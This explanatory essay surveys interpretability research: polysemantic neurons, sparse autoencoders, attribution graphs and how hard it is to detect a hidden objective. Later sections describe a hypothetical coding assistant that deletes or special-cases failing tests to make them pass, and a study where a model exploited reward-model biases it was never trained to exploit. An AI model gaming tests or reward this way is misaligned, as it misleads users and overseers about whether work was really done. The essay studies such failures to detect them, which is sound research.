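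He argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate it, while round shapes suppress it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. He also says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

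This contradicts an older account. *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether such a neuron might represent "sleekness", in which case it should also fire for snakes and ferrets. It says that researchers ran experiments of this kind and found that the neurons responded only to cats and cars. That cannot be true of this neuron if Cammarata is right that it responds to pool tables and bullet trains. The older experiments may have tested the wrong properties, since a neuron that ignores snakes does not detect sleekness but could still be V-detecting. InceptionV1 is publicly available, so other researchers can check.

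Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The change makes the claim more plausible but also weaker. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V with no cat in it, then "V shape" is a good description of what unites its inputs, but the neuron also carries some information about cats that a later layer could use.

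To illustrate Cammarata's point, Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, insulin and several other things, all of which turn out to be made in Italy. But a determined person could probably find a theme in almost any list of objects, so a proposed meaning has to predict new cases. An "Italian manufacturing" neuron should respond to Italian products that were not on the original list, and should not respond to a red sports car from Germany. The pool table and the dobermann test the V shape in this way, so they are better evidence for it than the cats and cars.

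### Recursive generalization

Cammarata offers a general explanation for neurons that look polysemantic, which he calls recursive generalization. He compares a neuron to a tree branch that grows smaller branches. In his example, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

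Gradient descent might produce such a neuron in stages. Once the neuron is active for "diy", later layers can use it to make words such as "shelves" or "drill" more likely. Those predictions are also good after "do it yourself", so a small weight change that makes the neuron respond to the full phrase lowers the loss, and training does not need to build a new detector. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its mixture of stray letters and home improvement was arbitrary.

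Under superposition, unrelated features would share neurons because they rarely occur together, so their interference does little harm. Recursive generalization instead groups meanings because the network processes them similarly, even if the similarity is hard for people to see. Cammarata says he helped propose both explanations and that the field, himself included, chose the wrong one.

His best example of a hidden similarity is a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing Base64. Base64 is a code that rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, so "product" becomes "cHJvZHVjdA==". When he decoded the Base64, he found "pr" words, and the Bengali also fit when he translated it. A researcher who had not decoded the strings would have seen an arbitrary mixture and counted the neuron as polysemantic.

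According to Cammarata, neurons can seem to have several meanings for five reasons: poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization, and superposition itself. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he does not claim to have explained every mixed neuron in every model. His examples show that some neurons called polysemantic had a theme nobody had noticed, but he would need counts to show that most do.

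### What the audits counted

The essay gives two preliminary counts, one for GPT-2 XL and the other for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Study | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% had a label that predicted their activity well |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% had one main meaning |
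| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood |

A pole appears to be one end of a neuron's activation range. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas a ReLU activation cannot fall below zero. The two ends push later layers in opposite directions and can respond to different inputs. *Neuron Persona Library* also treats the two ends separately. It pushed each of a language model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI.

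Counting clean poles makes a network look easier to interpret than counting clean neurons would. A neuron that detects French at one pole and sarcasm at the other has two clean poles but also two meanings. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean at both poles.

The headlines about a rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore compare different models and different units. thezvi, who admires the essay, says that no like-for-like jump took place. The two figures for GPT-2 XL do concern the same model, and a random sample of 500 should give a percentage accurate to within about 4 points, but the studies used different tests. In 2023, a label had to predict how active a neuron would be on each word-piece. In 2026, Cammarata, helped by modern AI tools, judged whether the neuron had one main meaning. A neuron could easily pass his test and fail the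 earlier one, even with the same label.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not consider the work "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The objection is strong because the Qwen3-32B audit counts a pole as having one main job even if it also has small related offshoots. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on who decides what is related, and how generously. A convincing audit would set the rule for what counts as related in advance and have people who did not write the labels test them on new text.

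Other recent evidence seems to point the opposite way. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, studied Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model in the same family. He looked for neurons involved in abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, and in topics, such as ecology. Very few neurons were involved in only one pattern or topic. To stop the model from recognising a tipping point, he had to silence 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. The model then described a text about collapsing ecosystems as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but it still named ecology as the subject. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect.

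Nordfors does not describe how he mapped the neurons, so his counts are hard to assess. They may also be compatible with Cammarata's, because whether a neuron has one meaning depends partly on the list of meanings one starts with. For example, a neuron that detects only sudden change would be useful for texts about ecology, politics and cell biology, and Nordfors would count it under all three.

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and its language-model audits as preliminary. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of weights, and that a technical paper will give the details. He also suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this "highly speculative". Some readers outside the field were less restrained; one, an OpenAI employee, thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific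 history".

The audits also leave out much of the network. Transformers have attention as well as neurons, and all their parts pass information through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that a rule such as ReLU makes each neuron a natural unit, but that nothing does the same for the individual numbers in the residual stream. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need separate tools for attention and for the residual stream, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

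### Readable neurons in combination

If Cammarata is right and researchers soon have correct labels for at least 96% of the poles in a model such as Qwen3-32B, that would be a great advance on 2023. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, which would leave between 65,000 and 130,000 poles unexplained. Nothing suggests that these serve a sinister purpose, but a few of them might be enough to implement a hidden objective.

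The labelled neurons may be a greater difficulty, because knowing what each neuron represents does not settle what several represent together, just as knowing the words does not settle what a sentence says. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example from Nanda, in which a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A researcher could label both neurons correctly and see nothing alarming in either label.

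Cammarata partly agrees. He does not expect to find a single neuron for deception, and thinks deceptive behaviour probably consists of smaller parts that nobody will recognise without inspecting the network. He proposes labelling everything in the network, which he argues may be easier than searching it for one vague concept. Each correct label limits what the neighbouring parts can be, as in a crossword, so he expects the work to become easier as more parts are labelled.

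That is a sensible reason for optimism about the labels, but labels for single neurons do not describe what the neurons do together. With 1.6 million neurons there are about 1.3 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. An investigator cannot check them all and has to use the connections to find out which combinations the network uses.

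## From readable parts to an explanation of behaviour

If a story mentions "Mrs Dunmore" and the word "Mrs" comes up again later, a language model will probably predict "Dunmore" next. Barez and colleagues describe how a tiny transformer made up of just two attention layers makes this prediction. Each layer contains several heads, small units that move information from one place in the text to another.

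At every word, a head in the first layer adds information about the word before it. The position of "Dunmore" therefore also carries the information that it comes after "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer gives most weight to positions that carry this information, which makes "Dunmore" more likely as the next word. When researchers disabled these second-layer heads, the model became worse at using earlier text.

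The behaviour depends on how one head uses the other's output. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation.

To explain a behaviour, a circuit has to be faithful, meaning that the parts it includes really cause the behaviour. It also has to be complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion, and it should hold for inputs that the researchers did not use to find it. For example, a circuit might correctly describe how a customer-service model looks up the refund policy but leave out another computation that keeps customers talking. That circuit would be enough for someone fixing a mistake about refunds, but it would not help someone find out whether the model has other goals.

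### Changing a part to see what happens

A part can be active whenever a behaviour occurs without causing it, so researchers test for faithfulness by intervening. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a researcher thinks that one component tells the later layers which state it is. She can ask the same question about Seattle, record the component's activations, and paste them into the Dallas run. If the answer changes to "Olympia", she was probably right. This is activation patching, and its basic measure is

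effect = M(original run) − M(run with the part replaced)

Here M is any number that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Olympia". If M is 4 in the Dallas run and −3 in the Seattle run, the two runs differ by 7. If pasting in the one component lowers M from 4 to −1.6, the effect is 5.6, or 80% of the difference.

Interventions can also mislead. Setting a component to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and the resulting damage then reveals little about what the component normally does. Amplifying a component has a similar problem. Amodei recounts that Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model Claude, which then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The feature can evidently make the model talk about the bridge, but other parts of the network might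 be able to as well.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Backup routes make completeness much harder to test than faithfulness. For example, a larger network could contain both A and B, the two small networks for exclusive-or. It adds half of A's output to half of B's and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.25.

| Input | Whole network | A's half only | B's half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
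| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes B's half, the network still answers all four exclusive-or questions correctly, so A's half is sufficient for the behaviour. But deleting A's half instead gives the same result, so A's half is not necessary. If she deletes only one half at a time, she might conclude that neither matters. If she finds A's half first and stops there, her circuit will pass every test on the four pairs but leave out half of the network. On the new input (2, 0), B's half alone would give a different answer.

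Large networks seem to have a lot of such redundancy. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. That is a good result for a study of how a model repeats names, but it leaves a serious gap in the evidence that a model has no goals beyond its instructions, because the unexplained 20–40% could include a second goal.

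### How a sparse autoencoder works

A circuit is easier to understand if its parts have clear meanings. If a network stores features in superposition, as overlapping directions, its neurons may be poor choices for those parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover the features. It converts the activations from one layer of the first network into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list.

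f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

h is the list of activations. The first line is the encoder, which produces the feature strengths f. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder's weights over a large collection of recorded activations, while the weights of the network under study stay fixed.

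The pentagon that stored five features (dog, apple, heart, chair and river) in two numbers gives a small example. Suppose only dog is present, so h is dog's arrow, with length 1. The encoder measures how far h overlaps with each of the five arrows, multiplies each overlap by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45. This gives 1 for dog, about 0 for its neighbours apple and river, and negative numbers for heart and chair, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder multiplies dog's arrow by 1, which recovers h exactly.

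The penalty is needed because different combinations of features can give the same error. Adding 1.62 times apple's arrow to 1.62 times river's gives the same two numbers as dog. Both descriptions have zero error, but the strengths of apple and river add up to 3.24, compared with 1 for dog, so the penalty is lower for dog. This approach assumes that activations usually combine few features. If an input really did contain that much apple and river, the autoencoder would wrongly describe it as dog.

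The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If the dog feature's true strength is 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest when f is 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ is 0.1. Many researchers now avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the most active features for each input, commonly between 32 and 150.

In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model, and found more than 30 million features. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, 30 million is about 3% of them.

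It is also unclear how much the features reflect the network rather than the autoencoder. Researchers who train two autoencoders on the same data, with different random starting weights, often find that fewer than half of the features match, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Features can also have gaps. A feature for words that start with S may stay at zero for "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the general one. An investigator who watched a feature for misleading customers could likewise miss a particular way of misleading them.

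### What the dictionary leaves out

In practice, the features never reconstruct the activations perfectly. The remainder, h − ĥ, matters a great deal for any claim that something is absent.

Suppose the dictionary for the pentagon has no entry for river. When river alone is present, its arrow overlaps slightly with dog's and chair's, but the encoder sets both features to zero. Every feature is then zero, so the whole activation is in the remainder. Someone who looked only at the features would think the input contained nothing, although later layers could still use river.

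Training does little to correct this if river is rare. Leaving river out adds a squared error of 1 each time it appears, so if it appears in one input in a million, the average loss rises by only a millionth. The dictionary entry would probably reduce the loss more if it stood for something common. A large dictionary therefore has a fair chance of including an aim that influenced nearly every conversation, because omitting it would add much more to the loss. But it may omit an aim that mattered only in unusual circumstances, and ordinary testing is likely to miss that aim as well.

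The usual measure of reconstruction quality can make the remainder look smaller than it is. Researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and see how much of the model's performance survives, compared with replacing the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4. The loss recovered is then 7.6/8, or 95%, but it is this high because the comparison is with a model that the zeros have badly damaged. A language model's loss is normally the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word, so the rise from 2 to 2.4 means that this probability typically fell by about a third.

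A researcher can delete the remainder and check whether a particular behaviour survives. If it does, the behaviour does not depend on the remainder for the inputs she tested, but it might for others. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state which parts of a network they covered. For example, they could report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores, instead of saying that no deception circuit exists.

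### Readable features in random networks

If sparse autoencoders recover what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. They copied the models, replaced every weight in the copies with random noise of the same average size and spread, and trained sparse autoencoders on both the originals and the copies.

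Another language model wrote a label for each of 100 features from every autoencoder. It was then given passages with some words marked, and used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of reconstruction quality were also similar in many cases. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random numbers for every word, so that repeats of the same word had different inputs.

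A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the word "cat" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for "cat" and a labeller can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they mostly responded to one word or a few.

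The result shows that a high average score for readable labels is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found what training produced. A dictionary of readable labels may largely describe the words in customers' messages rather than what the model does with them. But the result does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and earlier research on chess-playing transformers found that autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

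Practical tests have been disappointing too. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks, such as detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property off a network's activations, did better. Barez and colleagues report that in other studies too, when researchers have labelled examples of a concept, methods that use the labels often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting it.

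This is a strong reason not to use an autoencoder to look for harmful requests, because people can easily collect examples. It is a weaker reason not to use one to look for hidden objectives, because an autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples, and nobody can collect those for an aim that nobody has thought of.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how the network gets from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) introduced a method for tracing those steps. The researchers built a replacement model, a copy of an 18-layer language model in which a more readable component replaces the neurons.

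That component is a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder receives the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. The transcoder's features therefore replace a step of the computation. "Cross-layer" means a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The training loss again combines squared error with a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

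For each prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible next words, and its arrows show the direct effects of one node on another. The researchers hold attention fixed at the values from the original run, which makes these effects simple to compute. Each effect is the strength of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The contributions to "Texas" from all sources add up to its total input.

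According to Amodei, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". This is more informative than the correct answer alone, which a model could also give by memorising that Dallas goes with Austin. Researchers can test the account with *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, which lets them set any feature to a chosen value and see how the output changes.

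Like an autoencoder, the transcoder leaves a remainder, which the graph includes as error nodes. These have arrows to other nodes but no labels. The graph improves on a plain list of features because a researcher can at least see how much of an answer comes from something she cannot read.

### How often the graphs explain an answer

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the examples they published were successes. The Dallas graph is one of those examples, so it shows the method working better than it usually does. The researchers also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and a stricter standard might give a lower figure.

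When the researchers replaced every layer of neurons with the transcoder's output, the resulting replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts in a standard collection of text. For an individual graph, they add corrections that make the replacement model match the original exactly. Barez and colleagues warn against reading much into this exact match. The corrections guarantee it, and they contain whatever the features failed to capture.

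Because attention is held fixed, the graph can also show only what happens once the model has drawn on the word "Dallas", not why it drew on that word instead of another. An aim that worked mainly by directing attention, for example towards any sign that a customer is about to leave, could be largely missing from the graph.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for popular open models, describing the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the graphs. But by late 2026, Barez and colleagues could list only a few applications, including a study of how a model judges that one number is greater than another and an analysis of how models represent different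 languages.

They say this is because the transcoders are hard to train and the graphs are hard to use. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-weight model from Google, took about 3,844 hours on a high-end chip. An AI company can easily afford that, but the cost rises steeply with the size of the model. By Barez's formula, going from 18 layers to 36 multiplies the number of weights in the transcoders by 3.7, and doubling the width of the layers multiplies it by 4. The graphs can also be so large that researchers have to prune them or merge their nodes before anyone can follow them.

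Many newer language models send each word-piece through only a few of their many smaller networks, called experts. Changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, so it is hard to separate the activation's own effect from the effect of switching experts.

Some researchers instead build circuits from the network's own neurons, which leaves no remainder. If Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons have readable meanings, this could become the better approach.

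### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect access to a small network may not yield one correct explanation. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues searched a small network for circuits that accounted for its behaviour and for ways of interpreting those circuits. They found many of each that fitted. Philosophers and statisticians would call the explanation non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single it out.

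The network that combines A and B has this problem with its circuits, since each half reproduces all four answers on its own. A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. B has one neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and another that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). One interpretation is that B counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. Another is that the first neuron detects "at least one" and the second detects "both", so B computes "at least one but not both". Both interpretations fit every activation on the four input pairs.

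Later papers have replaced published explanations more than once. Besides the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, Barez and colleagues describe a series of papers on small networks that learned group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

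How much this matters depends on where the explanations disagree. We can trust B's answers on the four pairs without deciding whether it is counting or detecting. But it would be worrying if one explanation of a customer-service model included a preference for longer conversations and another, equally well supported, did not. Researchers can sometimes distinguish between such explanations by finding an input or intervention for which the explanations predict different results, as (2, 0) distinguishes A from B.

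### The cost of finding circuits

Finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour by trying every combination of parts would take too long, even with only 100 parts. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a cleverer method could avoid this. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple layered networks, which means that no known algorithm solves them in a reasonable time in every case as the networks grow. Such proofs concern the worst case. Finding the shortest delivery route is intractable in the same sense, yet delivery companies still plan good routes by accepting ones that are slightly too long. A slightly incomplete circuit may be much less acceptable in a search for a hidden objective.

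In practice, researchers use shortcuts. One is to remove connections one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the behaviour, which takes a separate run of the network for each connection. A faster method estimates the importance of all connections at once from the slopes that gradient descent uses. The estimate can be badly wrong when a small change has no effect but a large one does. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of zero at x = 0, so the method would estimate that x does not matter, but raising x to 3 changes the output from 0 to 2.

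Theoretical work also suggests that, in at least some kinds of network, someone could hide a behaviour so well that no efficient inspection method would find it.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious in his own forecast, saying he would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

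Neel Nanda argued the same year that inspection will not reliably find deceptive AI, but that it is useful as one layer of defence among several. His position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds, because a scan that detects most problems would still miss some, and Nanda does not deny that inspection catches things. They differ over how much a company could rely on a clean result. If Amodei gets his scan, a clean result could be a main reason to release a model, whereas on Nanda's view it should never be more than one of the reasons.

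An extra check helps less if it fails in the same cases as the others. With unrelated failures, testing that misses one hidden objective in five and inspection that misses half would together miss one in ten. But the failures may well be related, since rare objectives are hard to detect with either method.

By late 2026 the evidence favours Nanda's view. Barez and colleagues find that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. They conclude that inspection should be one of several layers of defence, and they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Amodei's date has not passed, and progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the work. But a method that gives satisfying insight into a quarter of prompts would have to improve enormously in about a year to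 detect most problems reliably.

Some researchers think partial understanding is the wrong goal. Leo Gao argues for what he calls ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer models completely, because he thinks only a full account could rule out hidden failures. That reasoning is hard to fault, though he acknowledges that the tools are still far from achieving this. To get closer, Gao and colleagues have trained networks to be easier to read by forcing more than 99% of their weights to be zero. The resulting circuits are much smaller, and tests show that they are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviours they explain. But such networks take far more computing power to train, and the researchers have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in Qwen3-32B.

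## What it would mean for a network to have an objective of its own

People use the word "objective" for at least three different things, so even a complete account of how a network works would not settle whether it has one. A company's claim that its model has no goals beyond its instructions can be true under one meaning and false under another.

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write software. For each task, the model receives a request and some tests, which are short programs that check whether its code gives the right results. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The model cannot change the test files during training, so the aims "do what the user wants" and "make the tests pass" nearly always lead to the same code. After release, the model works in customers' folders, where it can also edit the tests. If it can't fix a bug,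 it can still make the tests pass by deleting the line that checks for the bug, which would achieve the second aim but not the first.

### Training, behavioural and internal objectives

The training objective is the loss or reward that the developers chose, and it would be the same whatever the model had learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) points out that once training is over, a model's output no longer depends on the objective that shaped it.

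A behavioural objective is the goal that best summarises what a system does. Using such a goal to predict the system is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. You treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. But anything has a behavioural objective if we count every description of behaviour as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing a goal to a system is therefore useful only if it predicts the system's behaviour better than a description without one.

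Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They record the path τ that a system takes and compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule for acting that involves no goal, and η is the probability assigned to each goal or device beforehand. In a small grid, one system always went to the square where its target used to be. Its path was millions of times more probable if it had a goal than if it was a device. Another system got stuck when its starting point was moved, and its path was about 14 times less probable if it had a goal than if it was a device. The method is impractical outside toy cases because nobody can list all the goals a language model might have.

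An internal objective is a goal that a system represents internally and uses to choose what to do. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss. They call a network produced by gradient descent a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", if the network is also an optimizer.

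The network's objective need not match the one it was trained on. Purely as an analogy, Hubinger and colleagues point to evolution, which selects organisms for spreading their genes, though people rarely care about doing so and some decide not to have children.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a lookup table

Engineers design a thermostat rather than train it, so it has no training objective. The goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour well, but the rule "turn the heating on below 20 degrees" also predicts it well without mentioning a goal. The thermostat stores a target temperature, and turning the dial changes that target and therefore what the thermostat does. But Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer, because it doesn't search through possible actions.

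A thermostat's goal is easy to satisfy in the wrong way. If you put a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room freezes. *Desire homuncularism*, a philosophical paper on what it takes to care about something, calls such goals "thin". It suggests that even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had a thin goal despite its complex model of the game. "Make the tests pass" is also thin, because deleting a test satisfies it as well as writing working code does.

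A traditional chess engine examines possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best result. Its scoring function is an internal objective in the full sense, and a programmer can point to the lines of code that contain it. "It is trying to win" is also a very good summary of its behaviour, because even a weak player who could not predict any of its moves could use it to predict the result of the game.

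The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. A chess version would list the engine's move for every possible position. Nobody could build a table that large, but it would play exactly like the engine. It would have the same behavioural objective but no internal one, because it would not search through moves or score positions.

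The difference between storing good responses and searching for ways to achieve a goal matters when a network meets an unfamiliar situation. A network that has only stored responses will probably do something useless, while one that searches may find a way to achieve its goal that nobody has seen before.

The developers know the coding assistant's training objective exactly, and its behaviour in training fits two behavioural objectives. It may also have an internal objective, which it uses to compare possible edits by how likely they are to produce a pass, or it may just have thousands of separate habits that each earned reward.

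### What "no goals beyond its instructions" could mean

A company that says its coding assistant has no objective of its own could mean that, apart from the goals in its instructions, the assistant contains no representation of a goal that steers its behavior. Evidence for this has to come mainly from inspecting the network. A researcher would look for a representation of some other goal, change it, and see whether the assistant acts differently.

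The company could instead mean that the assistant's instructions explain everything it does. Testing can provide direct evidence about this, especially when the candidate goals conflict, as in a task with a hard-to-fix bug and an editable test file. Taken literally, the claim is false of every assistant. A request to sort a list doesn't explain the choice of variable names, and developers deliberately train assistants to refuse some requests whether or not the instructions mention them. A more sensible version would be that no unexplained behaviour consistently pushes towards some result.

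It could also mean that the assistant has no preference that stays the same across contexts. To test that, one would offer the same choice many times, varying the wording, programming language and role, and check whether the answer stays the same. Economists have begun to do this. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a newsletter article about a paper of the same name from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, describes researchers experimenting on a language model as they would on an undergraduate. For example, they had it divide a pot of money or choose between a bad job now and a better one later.

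Any of these claims can be true while another is false:

- Suppose the assistant edits tests out of a collection of habits. No internal goal steers it, but its instructions don't explain what it does.
- Suppose it has "make the tests pass" as an internal objective, but every customer locks the test files. Its behaviour then gives no cause for concern, although the goal is there.
- Suppose it edits tests in one programming language but not in others. Its behaviour needs explaining, but it has no stable preference.
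- Suppose it recommends one company's cloud service in every context, because of many separate associations between words. It has a stable preference that nothing inside it represents as a goal.

If the test files were locked, the assistant would have a clean record, so a company that has only tested its model should claim only that it has seen no unexplained behaviour.

### Other reasons for deleting a test

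Suppose a customer finds that the assistant has deleted a failing test. A hidden objective would explain this, but so would several more ordinary causes. Follow-up experiments could help tell them apart.

| Explanation | Why the assistant deleted the test | What a follow-up should find |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It treated a valid test as out of date | It stops when the user explains that the test is correct |
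| Habit | Programmers in its training text often change tests and code together | It also edits tests that already pass, and does nothing special if the file is locked |
| Persona | The conversation cast it as a careless programmer | It stops when it has a different role |
| Over-eager reading | The user wrote "get these tests passing, whatever it takes" | It stops when the instructions are clearer |
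| Hidden objective | Deleting the test produces a pass | If the file is locked, it finds another route, such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer |

The best sign that a system has an objective is that it reaches the same result by different means, including means that training never rewarded, so a single deleted test is not enough to show that it has one.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers used the same idea to check that they had given a model an objective and not just a set of habits. They invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate makes no sense. They taught a version of Claude about all 52 biases but trained it to exploit only 47. The model then exploited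 biases it had not been trained to exploit. Nothing connected these behaviours except what the model had learned about reward models, so an aim of getting high scores would explain the result better than 47 separate habits, which would not explain it.

Personas are harder to separate from objectives. Anthropic notes that a language model can play many characters, which may have the same knowledge but different objectives. It may be wrong to say that a model has an objective when only one of its characters does. But if training has made that character the default, and it appears in nearly every conversation, customers will see little difference between the model having the objective and only the character having it.

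### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on.

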